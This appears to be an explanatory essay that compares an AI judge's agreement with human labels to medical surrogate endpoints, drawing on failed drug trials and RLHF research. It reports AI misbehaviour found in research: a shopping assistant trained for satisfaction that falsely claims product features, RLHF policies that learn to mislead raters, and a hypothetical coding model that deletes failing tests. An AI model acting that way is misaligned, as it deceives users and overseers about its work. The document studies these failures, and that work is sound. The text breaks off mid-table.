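# Does a judge's agreement with humans predict how aligned the trained model will be?

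## Judges, trained models and surrogate endpoints

Developers often train AI language models on the verdicts of a judge, a second model that scores or compares the first model's outputs. Before training starts, they usually measure how often the judge's verdicts match human labels on a fixed set of outputs. If the verdicts match 85% of the time, for example, the developers expect a model trained on this judge to be aligned with what people want. They are using a measurement of one model to predict the behaviour of another that does not exist yet.

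Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure blood pressure in place of strokes. Since the late 1980s they have developed methods for testing whether such a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, can be trusted. Those methods also offer a way to test the developers' expectation, provided the two fields are compared carefully.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with those of human experts on chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. The judge was meant for comparing finished chatbots, but later work uses the same kind of evidence to justify using a judge in training. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate phone apps. No program could check whether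 an attempt had succeeded, so a language model judged each one. On 296 attempts labelled by humans, the judge agreed with the human labels in 90% of the English tasks and 89% of the Chinese ones. The researchers concluded that this justified using it to supervise training. Their later experiments varied the number of phones and tasks and the training set-up, but none compared models trained with different judges.

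*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reasoned in the same way about a model that searches for and calls software tools. Its judge matched human labels on 100 trajectories (records of everything the model did on a task) in 89% of verdicts on quality, 83% on faithfulness to the tool results and 81% on whether those results were sufficient for the task. The paper took these figures as evidence that the judge provided a reliable reward for training. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) used agreement with three legal experts to choose among three candidate judges. The experts and the judges rated the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 cases, and the researchers adopted Qwen3-32B, whose ratings correlated best with the experts' and which was also cheap to run.

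### From human labels to a judge

The model being trained, called the policy, normally starts as a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from examples of good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the next step, in which annotators see a prompt with two outputs and mark the better one. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one example, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. The annotator prefers a model's answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change over another model's answer that names Jacob Zuma.

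Many thousands of such labels can train a reward model, which is a judge that usually gives each output a number. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model, removing its final layer and adding a part that produces a single score. To connect scores with labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

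Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred output, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if $y_w$ scores 1 point higher and about 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

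A prompted language model can also serve as the judge, without any preference training. Human labels may then be used only to check the judge, not to build it. Yue and colleagues use a judge of this type. It reads the task, the tool results and the final answer, then gives three verdicts, each yes, partial or no. A fixed rule converts the pattern of verdicts into a reward between −0.5 and 1.5.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

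For a judge that scores outputs, agreement has an exact definition. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the accuracy of a reward model on a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,D}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the output pairs come and $r_G$ is the true quality that the judge ought to track. In words, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order. Since nobody can observe $r_G$ directly, human labels stand in for it in practice, and an accuracy of 85% means that on 1,000 labelled pairs the judge ranked 850 as the annotators did. For a judge that passes or fails single outputs, as in the phone experiment, the corresponding figure is the share of outputs on which verdict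 and label coincide. Annotators disagree among themselves, so 100% is not a realistic target in either case.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distance between them. A judge that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Accuracy also depends on $D$. Benchmarks typically contain outputs from a mixture of models, whereas during training the judge scores the policy's own outputs, known as on-policy outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the two sets of outputs differ substantially.

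One reason developers measure agreement before training, rather than waiting to see what the policy does, is that they can test the reward model on its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this as an advantage of separating reward learning from policy training. Another reason is that checking a judge takes far fewer trajectories than training a policy. Yue and colleagues needed labels for 100 trajectories to check their judge, while their training run went twice through 16,384 prompts with eight attempts at each, or about 262,000 trajectories.

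### Optimising against the judge

The judge influences the final outputs through an optimisation method. The simplest is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is selection rather than training, because the policy does not change. A larger N gives the judge more influence because there are more outputs to choose from.

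PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, does change the policy. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts its probabilities towards those that scored well. In the usual set-up the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

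The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO also limits the size of each update. After every update the policy generates new outputs for the judge to score, and these may become quite unlike anything in the labelled set.

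DPO, or direct preference optimisation, reaches for the same aim without a separate reward model. For a given score function the expression above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around gives the score in terms of the policy,

$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$$

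where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels, and what remains contains nothing but probabilities that the policy can compute. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected outputs, raising the probability of the first relative to the second. A judge enters this procedure only if it chose which output counts as preferred. Where annotators labelled all the pairs themselves, there is no judge, and its agreement with people is not an issue.

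All of these methods optimise for the judge's scores, and developers hope that quality will follow. Liu and colleagues call the learned reward "only a surrogate" for the utility that the policy is meant to serve, and add that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that the trained policy will be well aligned. In medicine, the word "surrogate" has a narrower meaning.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

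An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse in a trial to answer a particular question. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a clinical outcome as how a person feels, functions or survives. An endpoint that measures such an outcome directly is the true endpoint. A surrogate endpoint replaces the true endpoint in a trial. Researchers expect it to predict the clinical benefit, based on earlier scientific evidence, but it does not measure the benefit itself.

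Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate for a true endpoint, stroke. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants, of whom 4% had a stroke over a median of about four years. A trial that counts strokes therefore needs thousands of people and years of follow-up, while a change in blood pressure shows up quickly and in far fewer patients. In the pooled data, lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 5 mmHg reduced the risk of stroke by 13%. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists a reduction in blood pressure among the surrogates on which regulators have approved drugs without requiring further trials to show the clinical benefit directly.

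Before accepting blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for stroke, a regulator needs to know that a treatment's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes, a test that some plausible surrogates have failed. It is not enough that people with high blood pressure have more strokes. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) calculated both effects for each of 18 trials. The effect on blood pressure, the surrogate, was the fall in average pressure from baseline among treated patients minus the fall among controls. If pressure drops from 165 to 150 mmHg on the drug and from 165 to 160 on placebo, for example, the effect is 10 mmHg. The effect on strokes, the true endpoint, was the stroke rate among controls minus the rate among treated patients, divided by the control rate.

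### The correspondence

Training on a judge can be described in the same terms. The treatment is the choice of one judge over another, since a policy always trains on some judge.

| Medical term | Blood pressure and stroke | Training on a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Drug instead of placebo | Training on judge B instead of judge A |
| Trial | One randomised comparison of drug and placebo | One comparison of a policy trained on B with a policy trained on A |
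| Patient | A person in the trial | A prompt, or the policy's output for it |
| True endpoint | Stroke | The trained policy's audited behaviour |
| Surrogate endpoint | Fall in blood pressure during the trial | Judge-human agreement, or the judge's score of the trained policy |

Audited behaviour here means what people or independent checks find when they examine the policy's outputs without relying on the judge. In the legal sentencing study, for example, judge A could be GPT-4o and judge B Qwen3-32B. A trial, as the table uses the term, would train two copies of the same starting policy, one on each judge, with the same prompts and amount of optimisation. It would then compare the sentences each policy predicts with those that courts imposed. Someone who chooses B because its ratings are closer to the experts' is predicting the result of that trial from the surrogate.

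Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies a similar scheme to changes in AI products. Each product change is a trial, the resulting shift in an automatic evaluation score is the effect on the surrogate, and the resulting shift in user behavior is the effect on the true endpoint. For a customer support system, a judge might assess whether each reply resolves the customer's problem, while the true endpoint is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without a human stepping in. Schultzberg distinguishes judge-human agreement, which concerns single outputs, from trial-level surrogacy, in which effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true endpoint across many interventions. Schultzberg's product changes can leave the judge unchanged, whereas in the table the judge is what differs between the two arms.

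### Two candidates for the surrogate

That difference weakens the analogy, and it is why the last row of the table has two entries. Doctors measure blood pressure in patients who are already on the treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group accordingly classes surrogate endpoints as response biomarkers, which show a biological response in someone after exposure to a product. Developers measure judge-human agreement before any training, on outputs that need not come from the policy. This agreement is a property of the judge, which corresponds to the treatment in the table. The nearest medical counterpart is perhaps a laboratory property of a drug, such as how tightly it binds to its target in a test tube.

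Checking a judge's agreement with humans is also like testing a measuring instrument. The same glossary describes analytical validation as establishing that a test is accurate and precise, and notes that this does not establish that the test is useful. A blood pressure cuff may match a more exact method on every patient, but that match is not evidence that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Unlike a cuff, which only measures, a judge also changes the policy, so it is both instrument and treatment.

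The judge's score of the trained policy is the closer match to a medical surrogate. It comes after the treatment, from the outputs of the policies under comparison, and it can differ from one output to the next as blood pressure differs between patients. Agreement cannot vary in this way. Within a single comparison it takes one value for judge A and one for judge B, so it carries no more information about individual outputs than the name of the judge does. Written as effects, the two candidates are

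$$\Delta_{\text{agreement}} = \mathrm{acc}_D(B) - \mathrm{acc}_D(A)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_B}\big[r_J(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\big[r_J(x,y)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the policies trained on the two judges, both expressions average over prompts, and $J$ is the judge that does the scoring. $J$ has to be the same for both policies. Scores from two reward models have no common zero, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, and subtracting one from the other would be like comparing temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If $J$ is judge B, on the other hand, one of the two policies has trained on the instrument that now measures it. A third judge avoids this particular asymmetry, although its errors may still fall unevenly on the two policies. Schultzberg shows that a judge with equal accuracy on both arms merely rescales the difference between them,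 while unequal accuracy can reverse its sign.

The two candidates would also save developers different work. If judge-human agreement predicted audited behaviour, a developer could choose between judges without training any policies. A judge score is available only after both policies have been trained, so it could save only the audit. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, and "judge-human agreement" (or "accuracy") should refer only to the measurement before training, and "judge score" only to the measurement after it.

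The work of Yue and colleagues includes both judge-human agreement, which was 81% to 89% on 100 labelled trajectories, and a judge score, which is the answer reward the policy earns during training. On API-Bank, one of their two benchmarks, a program compares the trained policy's tool calls with known correct ones, which is fairly close to an audit of that narrow skill. On the other, ToolBench, GPT-4.1 judges whether the policy succeeded, so the result is also a judge score, but from a judge that wasn't used in training.

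## What medicine learned from surrogates that failed

Several treatments have improved a surrogate endpoint but harmed patients. In the four cases below, doctors had reasons to trust the surrogate, usually that patients with better readings also had better outcomes. Judge-human agreement is similar evidence, since it shows that the outputs a judge prefers tend to be the ones people prefer.

### Four trials

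After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with such beats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s several drugs could suppress the beats. Doctors prescribed these drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

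The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling in June 1987, tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. Every patient first took the drugs without blinding, and only those who responded entered the randomised comparison with placebo. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required suppression at 80–90% of the irregular beats. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

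In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs should have prevented, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so monitoring those would not have revealed the harm. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that the investigators stopped a third drug, moricizine, in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

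Torcetrapib was a drug for raising HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. It worked by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. The ILLUMINATE trial tested it in 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, followed for a median of 550 days (American College of Cardiology, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*, 2010). All the patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib.

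After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, had fallen by 25%, so both surrogates had improved. But the investigators ended the trial early because patients on torcetrapib had a 25% higher risk of a major cardiovascular event and a 58% higher risk of death. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in risk of death ran from 14% to 119%, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

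Osteoporosis makes bones less dense and easier to break, and sodium fluoride makes them denser. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures took calcium with either fluoride or a placebo. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but lowered it by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone. The fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo group. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the trials of fluoride and also found that it made spines denser without reducing spinal fractures, and that higher doses increased the risk of fractures elsewhere.

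The last case concerns blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Doctors track it with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average sugar level over the previous two or three months. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%, or to standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%. The average HbA1c was 8.3% at the start, and the intensive group reached 6.4%, according to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment about two years early, when 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. Intensive treatment did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted together.

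ACCORD is the least clear of the four. Its estimate of a 22% higher risk of death has a confidence interval from 1% to 46%. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found that the two groups no longer differed in deaths from all causes, although the intensive group still had a 20% higher risk of cardiovascular death. After adjusting for patients who switched treatments, one reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, concluded that intensive treatment lowered the risk of death. The trial is better evidence that lowering HbA1c this far failed to bring the expected benefit than that it raises the risk of death.

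### How a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets gave an influential account of such failures in 1996, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, and DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, reproduces their diagrams. A surrogate has the best chance of working when the disease harms patients through the surrogate and the treatment works by changing it. They describe four departures from this:

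- The surrogate is off the causal path. It accompanies the disease but does not contribute to the harm, so changing it helps nobody.
- The disease harms patients along several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment works along a path that does not affect the surrogate, or affects it too little to notice.
- The treatment has effects of its own that are unrelated to the disease.

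All four trials found some harm, which narrows the possible explanations. If the surrogate is off the disease's causal path, or the disease has several paths, a treatment may help less than hoped or not at all, but neither explains why treated patients did worse. Either the treatment must have had some effect that the surrogate didn't capture, or pushing the surrogate so far must itself have been dangerous. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

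CAST fits the last item on the list, since deaths from arrhythmia rose among patients whose visible arrhythmias the drugs had suppressed. The trial could not establish how the drugs killed people. The extra beats may also have been off the causal path, a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, but the trial cannot settle this because the drugs' other effects outweighed any benefit from suppressing them. A judge could likewise reward a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. If good answers in the labelled set usually cite sources, a judge that rewards citations will often agree with the annotators. A policy trained on that judge may then add citations without making its answers any more accurate.

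Torcetrapib is a clearer case of side effects. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader (2007) thought these changes probably contributed to the cardiovascular harm. A rise in blood pressure of that size matters, but based on the trials pooled by Adler and colleagues, it seems too small to explain all of the 25% increase in cardiovascular events. The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful. A comparable failure could occur in AI if a judge read only a coding model's final report on each task. Training might improve the reports but also teach the model to delete tests that its code fails, and the judge would not see the deletions.

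According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone with fluorapatite, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. The same density reading therefore meant something different in a woman on fluoride than in a woman who had never taken it.

This is perhaps the closest medical parallel to training on a judge. Suppose that long, well-organised answers in the labelled set are usually better because the people or models that wrote them knew more. A judge that relies on length and organisation would often agree with humans. But a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to write long, well-organised answers without the knowledge that used to accompany them. The judge's scores would then rise even though the answers were no better, and its agreement with humans on the original pairs would be unchanged.

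The lack of a cardiovascular benefit in ACCORD is consistent with cardiovascular disease having several causes. High blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, as well as high blood sugar, damage the arteries of people with diabetes, and other arms of the same trial targeted them. Training with a judge that assesses only helpfulness could likewise make a policy more helpful but no more honest.

The extra deaths are harder to explain. Intensive treatment caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, which an average such as HbA1c can conceal. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* describes these episodes as the suspected cause, but NEJM Journal Watch notes that few of the deaths were attributable to low blood sugar. If the episodes were the cause, the harm came from lowering a useful surrogate too aggressively. That resembles overoptimisation,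 where continued training raises the judge's score while true quality falls.

Surrogates can also make a good treatment look bad. DeMets describes a trial of tight sugar control in 1,441 patients with diabetes, followed for an average of six years. The surrogate for loss of sight was the number of microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels of the eye. Early counts were worse under tight control, but in the longer run it clearly reduced visual impairment. Similarly, a developer could discard a judge for its mediocre agreement with humans when it would have trained a good policy.

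Judge-human agreement is measured before the trained policy exists, so it cannot reveal that policy's side effects. The judge's score of the trained policy can reveal only the side effects that the judge can detect.

### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate that held up. It was validated by meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, and DeMets and colleagues cite this work as a model of how to validate a surrogate. Still, the relationship is weaker than its reputation suggests. The Institute for Progress gives an R² of 0.58 for diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) and stroke, so differences in how much treatments lowered blood pressure account for 58% of the variation in how much they reduced strokes. The other 42% comes from chance and the treatments' other effects.

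There was a more direct reason to trust HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, because the virus causes the disease. A drug that keeps the virus from multiplying acts on the process that leads to AIDS and death, so viral load is unlikely to be merely correlated with those outcomes. Regulators now approve HIV drugs based on their effect on viral load.

An older HIV surrogate, the count of CD4 cells (immune cells that the virus destroys), is further from the cause of the disease and has been less dependable. DeMets describes a trial that compared two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months there was a statistically significant difference in CD4 counts of about 20 cells in favour of ddI. By the end of the trial, 100 patients on ddI and 88 on ddC had died. The difference in deaths may be due to chance, but it gives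 no support to ddI, the drug that did better on CD4 counts.

Bone density, which failed badly as a surrogate with fluoride, has since regained credibility. Regulators lost confidence in it in the 1990s, and companies then had to show that new osteoporosis drugs prevented fractures. The Institute for Progress estimates that such trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 participants and cost more than 500 million dollars. In 2013 a group of academics started the SABRE project to test whether density was a reliable surrogate. They pooled data on more than 150,000 participants in about 50 randomised trials and compared each treatment's effect on density with its effect on fractures.

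For spinal fractures, and for all non-spinal fractures combined, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65, a threshold researchers often use for a strong surrogate. The R² was lower for hip fractures, which are rarer. For these, the researchers instead calculated the smallest effect on density that predicts a real reduction in fractures, which was a 3.18% increase in total hip density. The US FDA (2025) accepted the surrogate on 19 December 2025, twelve years after the project began.

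The work was slow even though doctors had measured bone density for decades and the trials were already finished. Finding the data, which belonged to many companies, and negotiating access took most of the time. The project cost about $2 million, far less than a single fracture trial.

### One class of treatment at a time

SABRE's result is consistent with the fluoride trial. Most osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate the growth of new bone, and the resulting bone is normal. Fluoride acts on the chemistry of the bone instead, so the Institute for Progress regards it as an exception that reveals little about the other drugs. But fluoride raised density in the neck of the thigh bone, part of the hip, by 12%, far above the 3.18% that predicts fewer hip fractures for the drugs in SABRE. A regulator who applied that threshold to fluoride would probably have approved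 it. The threshold is safe to use only when there is some independent reason, such as knowledge of how a drug works, to think that the new drug resembles those in SABRE.

Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by its response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially, because patients who respond live longer than those who do not. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, work differently from chemotherapy and can have effects that appear only later. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 randomised trials of these drugs, in which the correlation between their effect on response rate and their effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the correlation was 0.42. DeMets and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume evidence from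 chemotherapy holds for checkpoint inhibitors, and warn that a surrogate may fail even for another drug in the same class.

How well a surrogate works depends on the disease as well as the drug. Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025).

For training on a judge, the counterpart of a drug class is an intervention class, the set of comparable training changes over which someone claims the surrogate works. Suppose reward models with higher agreement reliably gave better outputs when all were built from the same base model and used for best-of-N. That would be useful evidence about the next such reward model, but much weaker evidence about a prompted judge or about PPO, which, unlike best-of-N, changes the policy itself.

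### Accelerated approval and missing evidence

Regulators do not always wait for evidence like SABRE's. In the 1980s Robert Temple, an FDA official, distinguished validated surrogates, which could support full approval, from those only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. This distinction became the basis of accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, at the height of the HIV epidemic, for serious diseases that lacked good treatments. Under this scheme a company may sell a drug because it improves a reasonably likely surrogate, but must also run a confirmatory trial that measures the clinical benefit itself. The FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

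The scheme allows some mistakes in return for speed, so it depends on someone correcting them. The FDA did so with bevacizumab, which it had approved for breast cancer based on a surrogate, progression-free survival. It withdrew that approval after later trials found no effect on overall survival. More often, according to the Institute for Progress, cancer drugs approved on a surrogate stay on the market, and insurers keep paying for them, even when later trials show no improvement in survival.

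In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. Several large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest. The drug cost $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage. The manufacturer eventually withdrew the drug.

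AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports 206 accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2024, 50 of them for conditions other than cancer. The studies behind those 50 used 22 different surrogate or intermediate endpoints.

Many surrogates in regular use also lack the evidence that blood pressure has. Joshua Wallach and colleagues searched for meta-analyses on 37 surrogates from the FDA's table of those it accepts, all for chronic diseases other than cancer (reported in Craven, 2024). For 22 of the 37 (59%), they found no meta-analysis that related a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on a clinical outcome. For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 surrogate-outcome pairs. Only 59 of these pairs had a reported correlation or R², and the evidence was strong for 10 of the 59.

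A surrogate may be good even if no meta-analysis has tested it, and the FDA may hold unpublished data. But when researchers have tested surrogates, the results have often been disappointing. In cancer, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

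Organisations that pay for drugs can set a stricter standard than those that license them. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, does not accept an association among individual patients as sufficient evidence for a surrogate, particularly when it comes from a single trial (guidance quoted in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). Judge-human agreement on one set of labelled outputs would not meet that standard, because it is an association among individual outputs.

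Weir and Taylor recommend that regulators and payers use conditional approval more often, then reassess once confirmatory trials have measured outcomes that matter to patients. A developer who chose a judge only for its agreement with humans could do the same by auditing the trained model after deployment, provided that the developer would actually withdraw the model if the result were bad.

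## Choosing the outcome that agreement is meant to predict

The SABRE researchers could test bone density because everyone agreed that it had to predict fractures, which are definite events that matter to patients and that doctors can count. Alignment cannot be counted this way. One developer who claims that a judge will train an aligned model may mean that users will like the model, while another may mean that it will not lie to them. Evidence for the first claim can be worthless for the second, so anyone validating a judge has to choose the true endpoint before measuring agreement. Otherwise, a developer could pick whichever outcome favoured the judge.

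The main candidates for this outcome are the trained model's benchmark scores, new human votes comparing its outputs with another model's, the correctness of its answers, its honesty, and its behaviour in audits that test it in situations unlike its training.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so it is easy to run and makes policies easy to compare. But it usually leaves out the people who will use the model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial in which language models helped people identify medical conditions. When the models worked alone from complete descriptions written by doctors, they named the right condition in 95% of cases. When people consulted the models in conversation and made the final decision themselves, they named the right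 condition in 34% of cases, which was no better than people without a model.

Raman and colleagues split this gap into parts. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with messages written by patients lowered the score from 95% to 83%, and replacing single messages with conversations lowered it to 64%. A better benchmark could include both changes. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what people did with the answers, which no benchmark can measure without observing people. The sizes of the parts depend on the order of the steps and come from one trial, so they may not hold elsewhere. Still, training with a more accurate judge could produce a policy that scores higher on the first kind of test without helping its users.

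### Correctness and honesty

Correctness is the simplest outcome to use when a question has a known answer or a program can check the result. It doesn't apply to most personal advice, and it doesn't measure what a model does when it fails. Suppose two coding models each solve 70% of their tasks, but one reports its failures and the other always reports success. They score the same on correctness, but users can rely only on the first model's reports.

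*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats admitting failure as a separate outcome. It distinguishes false claims of success from answers that end without mentioning the problem, and the two need separate measurements. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a training technique called failure-conditional anchoring reduced both, but it came closer to eliminating the omissions than the false claims. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did not detectably change the average rate of either.

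Honesty concerns whether a model's claims match what it believes, not whether its beliefs are true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure indifference to the truth with an index:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives a statement when the researchers ask about it in a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ across many statements. The index is near 1 when the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs, and near 0 when the model either says what it believes ($r$ near 1) or systematically says the opposite ($r$ near −1). A model that repeats a falsehood it believes gets a good score, so honesty in this sense doesn't cover accuracy or harm.

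The same researchers tested a shopping assistant before and after training for user satisfaction. They controlled what the assistant knew about a feature that the customer wanted in the cheapest product:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

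Training mostly taught the assistant to say yes. If the researchers had tested only products that had the feature, without the cases in the other two rows, the assistant would have seemed to become more accurate. Liang and colleagues found that its internal beliefs had changed much less than its claims, and concluded that it had stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. A measure of honesty therefore needs to include prompts where the truth is unwelcome or unknown.

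### Human approval as a surrogate

Fresh preference votes, such as those users cast on Chatbot Arena, have an advantage over judge-human agreement because people cast them after training, on the trained policy's own outputs. But voters can only reward what they notice. If they can't check an answer, their approval is a surrogate for its quality, and judge-human agreement is in turn a surrogate for that approval.

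Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used PPO to train policies on two tasks. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

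In the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Each task used 250 questions. The reading task had two versions, one using a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other using one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

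| Task and judge | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

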